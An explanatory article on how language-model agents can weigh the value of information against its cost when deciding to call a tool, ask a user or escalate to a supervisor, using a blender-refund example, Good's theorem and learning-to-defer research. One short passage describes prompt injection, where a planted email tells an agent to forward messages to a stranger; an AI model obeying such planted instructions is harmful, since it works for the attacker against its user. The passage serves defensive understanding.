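# When an AI agent should call a tool or ask a human: weighing the value of information against its cost

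## What does an agent decide before it calls a tool or asks a person?

A language-model agent is a computer system in which a large language model chooses its own next steps towards a goal that a person has set. People use such agents to write software, book travel and answer customers. An agent rarely starts with every fact it needs, but it can usually learn more by searching the web, querying a database or asking a person. Each of these takes time, money or effort, so at every step the agent either acts on what it has or gathers more information first.

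Decision theory, the study of how to choose under uncertainty, has long had a measure for this choice, called the value of information. It is the expected gain in the outcome from learning something before acting, without subtracting the cost of learning it. An agent that follows the theory calls a tool or asks a person only when that gain exceeds the cost.

### The agent loop

*Building effective agents*, Anthropic's December 2024 guide for developers, describes agents as typically just "LLMs using tools based on environmental feedback in a loop". Each turn of the loop starts with a long text containing the model's instructions, the conversation so far and a description of each tool. The model writes its reasoning, then either a message to the user or a tool call. A tool call is a request to outside software to learn something (a search) or change something (a payment).

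A tool call is a short piece of text. For example, *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024), a test of customer-service agents, includes a tool for returning a delivered order. To call it, the model writes the tool's name, the order number, the items and the payment method to credit. Software then carries out the request and adds the result to the text, and the model continues from there. OpenAI's *A practical guide to building agents* lists common conditions for ending this loop, which include the model writing a message with no tool call, an error occurring and the run reaching a maximum number of turns.

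*Trustworthy agents in practice* (Anthropic, 2026) gives an example of why a developer cannot script an agent's steps in advance. An agent is filing receipts from a business trip when the company's system flags a hotel charge for exceeding the nightly cap. The agent does not know the cap or what other rules might apply. It could guess and resubmit, fetch the expense policy from a shared drive, or check with the user first.

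### Five options at each step

Suppose an agent handles customer service for an online shop, and a customer writes that her blender arrived broken and she wants a refund.

| Option | In the refund case | Who decides on the refund |
|---|---|---|
| Act now | Grant or refuse the refund on the strength of her message | The agent |
| Call a tool to learn more | Look up the order | The agent, afterwards |
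| Ask a clarifying question | Ask her what exactly is broken | The agent, afterwards |
| Escalate | Pass the case, or the approval of the refund, to a supervisor | The supervisor |
| Stop | End the run and tell her that the agent cannot settle the claim | Nobody, for now |

In everyday use, "asking a human" covers both clarifying questions and escalation. The agent still makes the decision itself after asking a clarifying question, whereas escalation means handing the decision, or the approval of an action, to the person.

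The controller is the part of the system that picks among these options. In most current agents it is the language model itself, guided by its written instructions. Papamarkou, Alquier and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue for a separate layer of software that keeps explicit probabilities, treats models and tools as black boxes, and makes another call only when the expected improvement outweighs the cost. They concede that simple prompting does well on short, low-stakes tasks where people can easily correct a failure. They argue for a separate controller because of longer tasks, where uncertainty accumulates and several tools may repeat the same mistaken evidence.

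Some tool calls only gather information, and others change the world. Yao and colleagues' simulated shop has eight tools that leave its database unchanged and seven that write to it. A needless look-up wastes the resources it uses. A mistaken write results in a wrong refund or a cancelled order, and it can also prevent later steps. In the simulated shop, an agent can return or exchange a delivered order only once, so if it processes one item too early, it may be unable to deal with the rest. Chen, Liu and Yu built their system in *When Should Service Agents Reconsider?* (2026) around the difference between gathering information and writing. On difficult requests, it runs an extra check just before any write to confirm that the agent has the right record and that the action will not block a later one.

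Software needs some way to tell read-only tools from destructive ones. The Model Context Protocol (2026), an open standard for connecting models to tools, lets a tool's supplier label it as one or the other. An application might then run a read-only tool at once but ask the user to confirm before running a destructive one. The standard treats a tool without labels as potentially destructive. The labels are only hints, since a dishonest supplier can put "read-only" on a tool that deletes files.

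Irreversible actions appear to be a small part of what agents do. In *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), Anthropic sampled 998,481 tool calls by its customers' agents and estimated that 0.8% were irreversible, such as emailing a customer. The estimate is rough because Anthropic's own model, Claude, classified each call separately, without seeing the wider system around the agent.

### Three roles of a person

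A person can be a useful source of facts for an agent. In *From Questions to Decisions*, Tang, Fan and colleagues (2026) set agents planning problems in which someone knows facts missing from the records. In one, the agent plans door-to-door rides with two vehicles. According to the records, vehicle 1 must be back by 11:40, but the dispatcher knows that today's deadline is 10:00, and a plan that ignores this may be impossible to carry out. The dispatcher also knows of a new return time for vehicle 2, which sounds just as important, but the same plan is best with or without it, so asking about it would gain the agent nothing. A person may also fail to mention a fact that matters. In 79 sessions, 19 participants played the person who holds the missing facts, and 43% of their replies to a wrong plan left out the fact that would have corrected it.

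In a second role, the person makes the decision. The supervisor who takes over the blender case may know no more about the blender than the agent does, but she contributes judgement or the authority to make an exception. This role can be hard to distinguish from the first. If an agent asks a traveller whether she cares more about price or speed, she supplies a fact about herself and the agent picks the flight, whereas if it shows her two flights and she picks one, she has made the decision.

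The person's third role is to give permission. The agent has already chosen an action, and it sends a permission prompt, which asks the person only to approve or reject it. Users of Anthropic's products can set each kind of action to "always allow", "needs approval" or "block", so that an agent may read a calendar freely but has to ask before it sends an invitation. Permission matters even when the agent is right. Yao and colleagues point out that an agent could return exactly the item the customer wanted without first getting her confirmation. The database would be correct, but the agent would have broken the shop's policy.

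All three roles occur in practice. Anthropic examined 500,000 completed turns of Claude Code, its programming agent, and had Claude classify the reasons the agent stopped. It stopped to offer the user a choice between approaches in 35% of cases, to clarify a vague or incomplete request in 13%, and to get approval before acting in 11%. Another 12% were requests for passwords or other access, which don't fit neatly into any of the roles. The roles should be valued separately because they improve the outcome in different ways. A fact can improve the agent's decision, a supervisor's decision replaces it, and a permission prompt helps only if the person stops something that should not happen.

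### Belief, expected utility and calibration

An agent's belief is the set of probabilities it assigns to the facts that matter for its decision. Someone who has lost her keys might think there is a 60% chance they are in her coat, a 30% chance they are in the kitchen and a 10% chance they are at the office. If she searches the coat thoroughly and doesn't find them, the probabilities for the kitchen and the office rise to 75% and 25%, keeping their 3-to-1 ratio.

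A language model has no ready-made list of this kind, so a designer has to build one. Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues (2026), in *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning*, have a model propose several things the user might mean and score how well each fits the conversation. The scored list serves as the belief, and the system revises it after each answer. Papamarkou and colleagues warn against the simpler method of using the model's next-word probabilities, because the next word can be almost certain while the fact that matters, such as whether the blender was broken when it arrived, is still uncertain.

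Utility is a number for how good or bad an outcome is. The expected utility of an action is the average utility of its possible outcomes, each weighted by how probable the agent believes it is. Suppose a traveller can reach the airport by bus for $5 or by taxi for $35, the taxi is never late, and missing her flight would cost her $400. If the bus has a 5% chance of making her miss the flight, it costs her an average of $5 plus 5% of $400, or $25, so she should take it. At 10%, the average is $45 and the taxi is the better choice. This calculation treats every dollar alike, but a traveller who could not afford to lose $400 might reasonably take the taxi even at 5%. The theory uses utility instead of money to account for such differences.

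Calibration is agreement between stated probabilities and actual frequencies. If a weather forecaster is well calibrated, it rains on about 80% of the days when she gives an 80% chance of rain. A calibrated forecast can still be uninformative, since a forecaster who gave the yearly average chance of rain every morning would be calibrated but wouldn't help anyone tell wet days from dry ones. Calibration matters here because the agent uses its own beliefs to estimate the value of a call. If it is 99% sure of claims that are true only 80% of the time, it will see little reason to check them.

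### What a call costs

Tool calls can cost money because many outside services charge by the call and model providers charge by the token, a chunk of text about the size of a short word. In *To Call or Not to Call*, Wu, Lee and colleagues (2026) let OpenAI's GPT-5.5 decide when to search the web and report search bills of $0.94 and $5.80 for whole tasks, each with several hundred questions. That is little per question, though every result also adds to the text the model has to process. Delay matters too. Chen and colleagues count computation, waiting time and extra messages to the customer as drawbacks of caution, so they keep routine requests on a fast path.

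A person's time is usually more valuable than a tool's. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues penalize their agent for the effort of reading a question and writing the answer. They also penalize it for giving the user a wrong result, since otherwise guessing would carry no penalty. Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Value of Information*, likewise weigh the expected benefit of a question against the mental effort it requires from the user.

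Privacy and exposure to harm are harder to quantify. A search query can reveal something about the user to whoever runs the search service. Papamarkou and colleagues propose that the controller treat the privacy penalty as uncertain and learn it from feedback, whereas many designers would set a fixed value. Tool calls that write data can cause harm if they go wrong, but even reading data can expose the agent to prompt injection.

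Prompt injection is planting instructions in content an agent reads to make it do the attacker's task instead of its user's. For example, an agent searching an inbox might open an email with instructions to forward the last ten messages to a stranger, and follow them.

According to the Model Context Protocol's maintainers, language models cannot reliably tell a user's instructions from those an attacker has hidden in a web page or calendar entry. A one-dollar look-up can therefore lead to much larger losses if the model follows the attacker's instructions.

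### Where the idea comes from

The mathematics of valuing information is much older than AI agents. In 1931 the Polish philosopher Janina Hosiasson proved the central result, that free evidence never lowers the expected utility of a decision if the decision-maker uses the evidence rationally. Howard Raiffa and Robert Schlaifer turned the idea into a method for business in *Applied Statistical Decision Theory* (1961), which shows how to calculate what a sample would be worth before paying to collect it.

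Ronald Howard's "Information Value Theory" (1966) gave the subject its name. Claude Shannon's information theory measures how much uncertainty a message removes, regardless of whether the message affects a decision. Howard argued that a message's value to someone making a decision depends on the consequences as well as the probabilities. He measured that value by how much the person would pay a clairvoyant for the information.

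Papamarkou and colleagues point to several papers from 2025 on how language-model systems should choose tools, ask clarifying questions and divide a budget. In 2026, several groups explicitly drew on Howard's work. *ToolGate* (2026), a paper on agents that work with images and text, treats each tool call as a value-of-information problem in Howard's sense. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues make almost the same objection that Howard made to Shannon. Many systems pick the question that most reduces uncertainty about what the user wants, but a question can score highly on that measure even when no answer would improve the result.

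The value of an agent's tool call is also hard to measure. *ToolGate* notes that a single run shows what happened with the call or without it, but not both, so nobody can tell from the record what the call was worth. Wu and colleagues get around this in experiments by running every question twice, once with the tool and once without, but an agent at work has to estimate the difference in advance.

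### The refund example

To treat the blender case as a decision problem, suppose that a wrong refund costs the shop $200, a wrong refusal costs it $100, and a correct decision costs nothing. Looking up the order costs $1, and asking a supervisor costs $15. A shop that handles thousands of such claims can reasonably measure utility in dollars, because its gains and losses average out.

Agents commonly handle cases like this one. Anthropic's 2024 guide listed customer support, including looking up order histories and issuing refunds, as one of the two most promising uses of agents. OpenAI advises developers to send large refunds to a person until they have more confidence in the agent. That advice applies the same rule to every large refund. To decide case by case, the agent would also need to know how likely the customer's claim is to be valid, how much the order record would change that probability,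 and how often the supervisor judges such claims correctly.

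## How much is a single tool call worth?

Suppose the agent handling the blender claim estimates from similar cases that the claim is 70% likely to be valid. It can refund the customer now, refuse her now, or pay $1 to look up the order first. The look-up is worth the improvement in the result the agent can expect if it sees the order record before deciding.

### The formula

Write b for the agent's belief, so that b(s) is the probability it gives to a state of the world s, such as "the claim is valid". Write U(a, s) for the utility of taking action a in that state. An agent that acts now takes the action with the highest expected utility, which is the sum in this formula:

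V(b) = max over actions a of Σ b(s) · U(a, s)

V(b) is the value of acting now. A tool call may bring any of several answers. After an answer y, the agent revises its belief to b_y by Bayes' rule: it multiplies the probability of each state by how probable the answer would be in that state, then rescales the results so that they add up to 1. It can then take the best action for the new belief, which is worth V(b_y). Before the call the agent doesn't know which answer will come, so it weights each one by its probability P(y). The value of information is the improvement over acting now:

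VOI = Σ P(y) · V(b_y) − V(b)

The agent should make the call if its value of information (VOI) is greater than its cost. This is a one-step rule because it values the call as if the agent had to act immediately afterwards.

Dong and colleagues turn the formula into a procedure for asking clarifying questions. A language model generates a few questions and plausible replies to each, with probabilities. For each question, the system estimates the value of its best action after each reply, averages these values by probability, and subtracts the value of acting now and the cost of asking. It asks the question with the highest result, and acts once no result is positive or it reaches a fixed limit on questions.

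Papers define "VoI" differently, even when their methods follow the same rule. Dong and colleagues use it for the gain minus the cost, while Nguyen-Hien and colleagues use it for the whole expected reward after the answer, which they compare with acting now in a separate step.

### The refund case solved

If a wrong refund costs $200, a wrong refusal costs $100, and the agent is 70% sure that a refund is due, refunding loses $60 on average (30% of $200) and refusing loses $70 (70% of $100). An agent that acts now should therefore refund. The two actions have the same average loss when the agent is two-thirds sure, so it should refund above that probability and refuse below it.

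Perfect information is an answer that is always right. With it the agent would make no mistakes, so its expected loss would fall from $60 to zero, and the answer would be worth $60. No other information about the claim can be worth more, so the agent can ignore any source that costs more than perfect information would be worth. At a belief of 99.6%, acting now loses only $0.80 on average, so a $1 look-up isn't worth making, however accurate it is.

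Real sources usually give imperfect information, which is sometimes wrong. Suppose the order record is right 90% of the time, for valid and invalid claims alike. Out of 100 claims like this one, the agent can expect:

| | Record supports the claim | Record contradicts the claim |
|---|---|---|
| 70 valid claims | 63 | 7 |
| 30 invalid claims | 3 | 27 |

Out of 100 claims, the record supports 66, of which 63 are true. When the record supports a claim, the agent's belief in it therefore rises to 95%, and it refunds. The three wrong refunds cost $600. The record contradicts the other 34 claims, of which 7 are true, so the agent's belief in those falls to 21%, and it refuses. The seven wrong refusals cost $700. The total is $1,300, or $13 per claim. The look-up cuts the expected loss per claim from $60 to $13, so it is worth $47, or $46 after its $1 cost.

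We get the same $47 by counting only the claims where the look-up changes what the agent does. The agent would refund all 100 claims without the look-up but refuses 34 with it, which saves $200 on each of 27 invalid claims and costs $100 on each of 7 valid ones. The shop would have done better without the call on those 7, but making it was still right because the agent couldn't have known beforehand which they were.

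Now suppose the customer has a long and honest record with the shop, and the agent's belief is 97%. If it acts now, it should refund, at an expected loss of $6. Out of 1,000 such claims, the record would contradict 97 valid ones and 27 invalid ones. Refusing all 124 would save $5,400 on the invalid claims but cost $9,700 on the valid ones. The agent should therefore refund even when the record contradicts the claim, since its belief would fall only to 78%, still above two-thirds. Neither answer changes the action, so the look-up is worth nothing and the agent shouldn't pay $1 for it. A more accurate record would be worth something only if it were right more than 94% of the time, and at most $6, the value of perfect information.

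With the original record, the look-up is worth something when the agent's belief is between about 18% and 95%. Its value peaks at $53 when the belief is two-thirds, where the agent is closest to changing its decision.

### Why uncertainty is the wrong measure

Being unsure is not enough reason for an agent to call a tool, because the value of the call also depends on what is at stake. Entropy, Shannon's measure of uncertainty, does not depend on the stakes, as Howard pointed out. It is measured in bits, and the toss of a fair coin has one bit of entropy however much money is bet on it.

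To see this, take two more claims. One is for a phone case, for which a wrong refund costs $2 and a wrong refusal costs $1. The other is for an espresso machine, for which a wrong refund costs $2,000 and a wrong refusal costs $100. The same order record, right 90% of the time, gives these results:

| Claim | Belief that it is valid | Expected entropy removed | Value of the look-up |
|---|---|---|---|
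| Blender | 70% | 0.46 bits | $47 |
| Phone case | 70% | 0.46 bits | $0.47 |
| Blender | 97% | 0.07 bits | $0 |
| Espresso machine | 97% | 0.07 bits | $44.30 |

An agent that calls a tool whenever it is unsure would pay $1 to look up the phone case, even though that look-up is worth less than 50 cents. It would also refund the espresso machine without a look-up, because it is 97% sure, and miss a gain of more than $43. When the agent is 97% sure about the blender, a look-up removes over a third of the remaining uncertainty on average but is still worth nothing.

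Counting correct decisions can mislead as well. *The Tool-Overuse Illusion* (2026) gives every correct answer the same reward, so a call is worth making if it raises the probability of a correct answer by more than its extra cost divided by that reward. If a correct answer is worth $2 and a search costs one cent, the search has to add more than half a percentage point. This rule works well for factual questions, where one wrong answer is often about as bad as another, but it fails for the espresso machine. An agent that refunds at once is right 97% of the time, and one that follows the record is right only 90% of the time, yet following the record cuts the expected loss from $60 to $15.70 because its mistakes, though more frequent, are much less expensive.

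Howard's example was a company bidding for a contract (1966; reprinted with a 1967 sequel in Howard and Matheson, 1984, *Readings on the Principles and Applications of Decision Analysis*). The company's cost was equally likely to be anything from $0 to $1 million, and the lowest rival bid anything from $0 to $2 million. The company's best bid is $1.25 million, for an expected profit of about $281,000. Knowing its own cost exactly before bidding would raise that profit by only about $10,000, while knowing the lowest rival bid would raise it by about $281,000.

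Knowing the rival bid is worth 27 times as much as knowing the company's own cost, although the rival bid's range is only twice as wide. This is because a company that knows the rival bid can bid just below it and win at the highest possible price. If it knows only its own cost, it can avoid unprofitable contracts, but it still has to guess how high it can bid. Knowing both facts would add about $302,000, which is more than the sum of the two separate gains, so valuing calls one at a time can understate what they are worth together.

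Howard calculated in his sequel how often the information would help. Learning its own cost would raise the company's profit 19% of the time, lower it 22% of the time, and leave it unchanged 59% of the time. The average gain would still be positive because the increases would be large enough to outweigh the decreases.

Entropy can be useful for decisions. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues show that choosing the question with the largest expected drop in entropy is a special case of the value-of-information rule. The two agree if questions are free and the agent's reward is the logarithm of the probability it gives to the truth, so that it gains only from being sure. *One if by Land, Two if by Sea* (2026) recounts how the statistician Dennis Lindley used Shannon's measure to rate experiments, and how Morris DeGroot later generalized entropy to reflect any kind of loss. For the blender, one such measure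 is the expected loss from acting now, which is $60 at a 70% belief and $6 at 97%. It is highest at a belief of two-thirds, whereas entropy is highest at 50%.

Nguyen-Hien and colleagues compared two versions of their system for answering ambiguous questions. One used value of information to choose what to ask and when to stop, and the other used entropy. Both took into account the effort they asked of the user. With a small model, Llama-3.1-8B, and the setting that allowed the most user effort, the value-of-information version asked 5.6 questions on average and scored 0.553 out of 1 for correctness, while the entropy version asked 9.1 and scored 0.536. The gain in correctness is small. In a variant where users could correct wrong answers, the entropy version's best score was slightly higher, at 0.58 against 0.57, but it needed 6.9 questions and corrections, compared with 3.6 for the value-of-information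 version. Another language model simulated the users, so the saving in real people's time has not yet been measured.

### Comparing two sources

An agent can often choose between tools that give information about the same fact, and sometimes one is better for every purpose. In 1953 the statistician David Blackwell found a test for this, which *The Blackwell relation defines no lattice* (2014) restates. One source is at least as good as another for every possible decision exactly when someone could imitate the second by adding noise to the first one's answers.

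For example, if an order record is right 90% of the time, reversing one in eight of its answers at random produces a source that is right 80% of the time. A source with 80% accuracy is therefore never preferable to the 90% record at the same price, whatever the stakes or the agent's prior beliefs.

Most pairs of sources have no such ranking. Suppose the shop has two automatic checks for bad claims. The strict check flags every invalid claim but also flags 30% of valid ones. The lenient check never flags a valid claim but misses 30% of invalid ones. At a 70% belief, the checks are worth:

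| | Strict check | Lenient check |
|---|---|---|
| Expected entropy removed | 0.38 bits | 0.48 bits |
| Value for the blender | $39 | $42 |
| Value for the espresso machine | $49 | $0 |

The lenient check removes more entropy in both cases, but it is better only for the blender, and only slightly. For the espresso machine, a wrong refund is so expensive that the agent would refuse a claim it thinks is 70% likely to be valid. If the lenient check raises no flag, that probability rises only to 89%, and the agent should still refuse, so the check is worthless. If the strict check raises no flag, the claim is certainly valid and the agent can safely refund it.

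*Coarse-graining and the Blackwell Order* (2017) gives pairs of sources in which one carries at least as much information as the other by Shannon's measure, whatever the starting probabilities, yet the other leads to better results in some decision. So unless tools pass Blackwell's test, a developer can't rank them by how informative they are and expect the ranking to hold for every decision.

### Good's theorem

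The look-up at a 97% belief was worth nothing before counting its cost, and only the cost made it a net loss. In general, free information never lowers an ideal reasoner's expected utility. This is Hosiasson's result, usually called Good's theorem after the British statistician I. J. Good, who proved it again in 1967. Frank Ramsey had sketched a version before Hosiasson, in a short note from the 1920s that was published decades after his death as *Weight or the Value of Knowledge* (Ramsey 1990).

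The proof compares acting now with waiting for the answer. An agent that acts now must pick one action and take its average result over all the answers it might have received. An agent that waits can pick the best action for each answer. Schwarz, in *Counterexamples to Good's Theorem*, describes these as the maximum of an average and the average of the maxima. The agent that waits could still pick the same action every time and get the same expected result as acting now, so having the choice can't make it worse off. In the blender case, refunding whatever the record shows loses $60, and choosing separately for each answer loses $13. Skyrms, in *The Value of Knowledge*, adds that the gain is zero only if the same action is best after every answer, or if the agent already knows what the answer will be.

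The theorem depends on several assumptions, and an AI agent can violate most of them.

The information must be free. A tool call never quite is, which is why the agent has to subtract the cost.

The agent calculates the expected gain from its own probabilities, including how reliable it thinks the source is. Suppose it thinks the order record is right 90% of the time, but the record is really no better than a coin toss. If the agent is 70% sure that claims are valid before it looks, it would refuse half of the valid claims and refund half of the invalid ones. The average loss would be $65, which is $5 worse for the shop than not looking. Good's theorem still holds from the agent's point of view, since the agent expects to gain $47 by looking. An attacker who controls what a tool returns can exploit this misplaced trust.

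The agent must also be sure that it will use the answer well. Good assumes that it will update its belief by Bayes' rule and then take the best action. Skyrms gives two exceptions. One is a prisoner who expects his captor to put a worm in his brain that will make him believe the opposite of whatever he learns. The other is a compulsive loser, who learns correctly and then picks the worst action. A more ordinary exception is an agent that reads a search result and carries on with its original plan. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues point out that information has no value to an agent whose choice doesn't depend on its belief.

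Good's proof assumes that the same options are available before and after the answer, but a language model chooses among the few actions it drafts, and these may differ each time. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues prove that asking still helps if the expected gain is large enough to cover the risk of poor drafts. Suppose rewards run from 0 to 1, and each draft has an 80% chance of coming within 0.05 of the best possible reward. If the model writes one draft after the answer, their result guarantees an improvement when the answer would raise the best possible reward by more than 0.24 on average. If it writes three drafts and reliably picks the best, an average gain above 0.058 is enough.

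Learning the answer must not change how good the actions are. In Schwarz's example, a reader prefers a crime novel to a biography, but if she first learns who the villain is, the novel is spoiled and she will choose the biography. Free, true information has made her worse off. One reply is that reading a novel with a known ending is a different action from reading it in suspense, so her options have changed and the theorem doesn't apply. Schwarz's own diagnosis is similar. The reader learns who the villain is and also comes to know that she knows it, and the second fact ruins the book.

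The guarantee requires that the facts not depend on whether the agent looks or on what it then does. In Newcomb's problem, a reliable predictor has put $1 million in a closed box if she predicted that a person would take only that box, and nothing if she predicted that the person would also take a visible $1,000. Skyrms considers someone who judges an action by what it would be evidence for, and who may look into the closed box before choosing. This person will refuse to look, because they would then take both boxes whatever they saw, and being disposed to do that is evidence that the closed box is empty. Standard decision theory avoids this result by separating what an action causes from what it indicates. A similar problem arises between competitors. *Learning the Value of Value Learning* (2025) notes that the guarantee fails in games where the state of the world isn't independent of the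 agent's action.

Finally, the agent must have exact probabilities. An agent with little evidence might say only that the claim is between 50% and 80% likely to be valid. Seamus Bradley and Katie Steele show in *Can free evidence be bad?* that Good's theorem doesn't extend to such imprecise beliefs under the plausible existing theories of how to make decisions with them.

Good's proof assumes that the agent learns the answer for certain, but the theorem doesn't require this. A blurred photograph of a broken blender, for example, only makes some facts more probable. Graves (1989), in *The Total Evidence Theorem for Probability Kinematics*, extended the result to uncertain evidence of this kind. Skyrms shows that the agent needs to trust the way its belief will change. If it thinks its later belief will be sound, then the average of its possible later beliefs equals its present belief, and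 the theorem follows. The blender look-up has this property because the agent has a 66% chance of moving to 95% and a 34% chance of moving to 21%, which average out at its present 70%.

### When the call changes the world

Good's theorem also assumes that gathering the information doesn't change the world. Skyrms illustrates a case where this fails with a film in which Costello has to keep a match dry and lights it to make sure that it is, which uses it up.

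Some tool calls, like Costello's test, change the world as well as provide information. An agent can find out whether a program deletes files by running it, or whether a card works by charging it. To value such a call, the agent should add up its direct effects, then calculate the best action after each possible answer, given what the call has changed. A free call with a perfectly accurate answer can still have negative value.

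Suppose the agent can send the customer a return label and have someone inspect the blender when it arrives. The inspection always gives the right answer, so the information is worth $60 when the agent is 70% sure the customer is honest. Postage costs $12. One honest customer in five gives up instead of posting the blender, which costs the shop $100, just as a wrong refusal would. This happens in 14% of all cases, so it costs an average of $14 per case. After subtracting both costs, the inspection is worth $34, less than the $46 from the unreliable but harmless look-up. If the agent were 97% sure, the perfect answer would be worth only $6, and losing honest customers would cost the shop $19.40 on average, so the agent should skip the inspection even if postage were free.

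An action taken for its own sake can also provide information. If an agent answers a vague question right away, the user may correct its interpretation, and the agent can try again. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues value such an answer as its immediate reward plus the expected reward of a second attempt after a correction, minus the effort of making the correction. Their system estimates a higher chance of correction when it has less confidence in its leading guess about what the user meant.

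In their test with Llama-3.1-8B, letting users correct answers reduced the total number of questions and corrections this system needed to between two and four, with about the same correctness. The other methods they compared asked more questions when users could correct answers.

Acting first to see what happens makes sense when mistakes are easy to undo and someone will point them out. The refund case doesn't meet the second condition. If the agent refuses a valid claim, the customer will probably complain, but a customer who receives a refund she wasn't owed has no reason to mention it.

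## When is it worth handing a decision to a person?

Escalation replaces the agent's decision with a person's, so its value depends on how often each would be right and how much harm their mistakes would do.

### The escalation threshold

Take an agent that has chosen an action and thinks it is right with probability p. If a mistake costs w and a correct action costs nothing, acting costs (1 − p)w on average. Handing the decision to a person costs c in time and effort. Assume for now that the person is always right. Escalating is then cheaper than acting when c < (1 − p)w, which rearranges to:

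escalate if p < 1 − c/w

The right-hand side is the escalation threshold. If an error costs four times as much as a review, the threshold is 75%. An agent that is 75% sure has a one-in-four chance of a mistake that costs as much as four reviews, so acting and escalating have the same expected cost. At a ratio of 20 to 1, the threshold rises to 95%. If a review costs as much as an error, the threshold is zero and the agent should never escalate. In *Act or Escalate?*, DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju (2026) derive this rule for language-model agents and prove that no other threshold has a lower expected cost if the agent is calibrated.

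*Classification with Reject Option* (2025) traces this rule to C. K. Chow, who wrote in 1957 about machines that recognize characters and may reject one instead of guessing. In 1970 Chow analysed how the error rate falls as a machine rejects more. For a yes-or-no question, Chow's rule has two cut-offs. If a rejection is a fifth as bad as an error, the machine should answer "yes" when the probability of "yes" is above 80%, answer "no" when it is below 20%, and reject anything in between. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) points out that the machine doesn't need the exact probability. In this example, the answer is "yes" at both 88% and 96%. An agent can therefore use rough estimates in most cases and needs precision only near a cut-off.

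A consistent bias is more harmful because it shifts the threshold. If an agent overestimates its chance of being right by 10 points and uses a threshold of 75%, it acts whenever its true chance is above 65%. At a true 66%, the expected cost of acting is 1.36 times that of the review it skipped. An agent that underestimates itself by 10 points escalates everything below a true 85%, even though at 84% the expected cost of acting is only 0.64 times that of a review. In general, a bias of μ moves the effective threshold to 1 − c/w − μ. A developer who knew the bias could cancel it by raising the threshold by μ, but DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju found that one model's bias can change in size and even direction from task to task.

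### Reviewers who make mistakes

In DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju's model, the person is never wrong, because the correct answer is whatever the person prefers. That suits a traveller choosing between a cheap flight and a fast one, but not a supervisor judging whether a blender arrived broken, who can be mistaken.

If the reviewer is right with probability a, escalating has an expected cost of c plus (1 − a)w for her mistakes, so the agent should escalate when its own probability of being right is below a − c/w. When w is four times c and the reviewer is right 95% of the time, this threshold is 70%, compared with 75% for a reviewer who is always right.

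This formula still assumes that every error costs the same. Yu, Liu and Zhang (2026), in *Cost-Aware Post-Hoc Deferral Under Calibration and Shift*, drop that assumption in a study of the Columbia River, where water above 18°C can harm migrating salmon. A classifier predicts from weather and river flow whether each day will be too warm, and an expert can review the prediction. The costs are illustrative: a review costs 1, a false alarm costs 3, and missing a warm day costs 100. Write r for the probability that the prediction is wrong and p for the probability that the day is too warm. The rule is to escalate when:

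r × (cost of that error) > c + (1 − a) × [p × (cost of a miss) + (1 − p) × (cost of a false alarm)]

The left side is the expected cost of acting on the prediction. The right side is the cost of the review plus the expected cost of the reviewer's mistakes, which are misses on warm days and false alarms on cool ones.

With a perfect reviewer, the system should escalate a "safe" prediction if it has more than a 1% chance of being wrong, but a "too warm" prediction only if that chance is above 33.3%. No single threshold works for both. If the system required 90% confidence for every prediction, it would accept a "safe" prediction with a 10% chance of a miss, at an expected cost of 10 reviews. It would also escalate a "too warm" prediction it was 85% sure of, even though acting on that prediction has an expected cost of less than half a review.

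Good estimates of small risks take a lot of data, though. Yu and colleagues trained a separate model to estimate r from several signs of uncertainty, and compared it with a version of Chow's rule that used only the classifier's confidence. The trained model was slightly better at ranking predictions by their risk of error, but it led to a higher cost per day, 0.567 against 0.416. Its training data contained fewer than a hundred errors, and it had to distinguish risks above 1% from risks below 1%.

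The researchers also simulated reviewers of different accuracy. The classifier was right on about 93% of the days that their system escalated, so a reviewer had to beat 93% on those days to improve overall accuracy. Overall accuracy fell from 92.7% to 91.3% with a reviewer who was right 90% of the time, and rose to 93.6% with one who was right 95% of the time.

A reviewer who was right only 70% of the time was worse than none. Even when the system allowed for her mistakes, the loss was 1.56 per day, compared with 0.60 for a fully automatic policy that adjusted its predictions to the unequal losses from different errors. Because a false alarm does little harm, the machine can issue a warning on a doubtful day. An agent should therefore compare escalation with the action it could take itself that has the lowest expected loss, which may not be the one most likely to be correct.

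All of these rules need a usable estimate of how likely the agent is to be right, which may not be available for an unfamiliar case. *Classification with Reject Option* separates ambiguous cases, where the evidence supports more than one answer, from novel ones, where the machine has seen little similar data. A machine can be confident and wrong about a novel case. Yu and colleagues therefore measure how far each day's data lie from the training data and, beyond a limit, set the estimated risk of error to at least 50%. When they moved the classifier to ten other river stations, it was wrong on between 34% and 83% of days. The safeguard sent every day at every station to review. This policy had the lowest cost at eight of the ten stations, but only with a perfect reviewer who had unlimited time.

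### Learning to defer

A reviewer's accuracy also varies from case to case. *Predict Responsibly* (Madras, Pitassi and Zemel, 2017) gives the example of a skin cancer model that has low accuracy, and correspondingly low confidence, on melanomas without pigment. Under Chow's rule, the model would pass those cases to a doctor. But if the doctor is even worse at recognizing them, the model should make the prediction itself. It should also pass the doctor a case it is fairly confident about if she is even more confident and her time doesn't cost too much.

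Madras and colleagues named this approach learning to defer. They train the model on the results of the whole system, including the person's decisions on the cases the model passes on. Chow's rule is the special case in which the person's expected loss is the same for every input.

A reviewer who is less accurate than a model on average can still be worth asking about the cases she judges well. In one experiment, researchers used a model to predict from criminal records which defendants would reoffend, and a second model played the human decision-maker. They told the second model which defendants went on to reoffend violently, but they also reversed 30% of its predictions for younger defendants, which made it less accurate overall than the first. The best combination of the two models still outperformed each one alone, because the first model learned to hand over more of the older defendants'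 cases and fewer of the younger ones'.

In *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, Mozannar and Sontag (2020) state that when all errors are equally bad and reviews are free, the ideal rule is to defer whenever the expert is at least as likely as the model to be right. They show that applying this rule by training the model, separately estimating the expert's accuracy, and comparing the two can waste the model's capacity. Suppose the expert is perfect on the larger of two groups of cases. A simple model trained on all the cases may do poorly on both groups, when it could have concentrated on the smaller group and left the rest to the expert.

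They therefore train the model and the deferral rule together. In a test with images, they simulated an expert using labels from ordinary people, which were 95.2% accurate on average but only 91% accurate for cats. The jointly trained system was 96.3% accurate. The system that compared separate estimates was 95.1% accurate, about the same as the simulated expert alone.

A good reviewer doesn't guarantee a fair result, either. In another of their tests, a model that flagged hateful or offensive tweets had a false-positive rate 23 percentage points higher for tweets in African-American English than for others. The simulated expert's gap was only 3 points, but when the system chose between the two by comparing confidence, the gap grew to 45 points.

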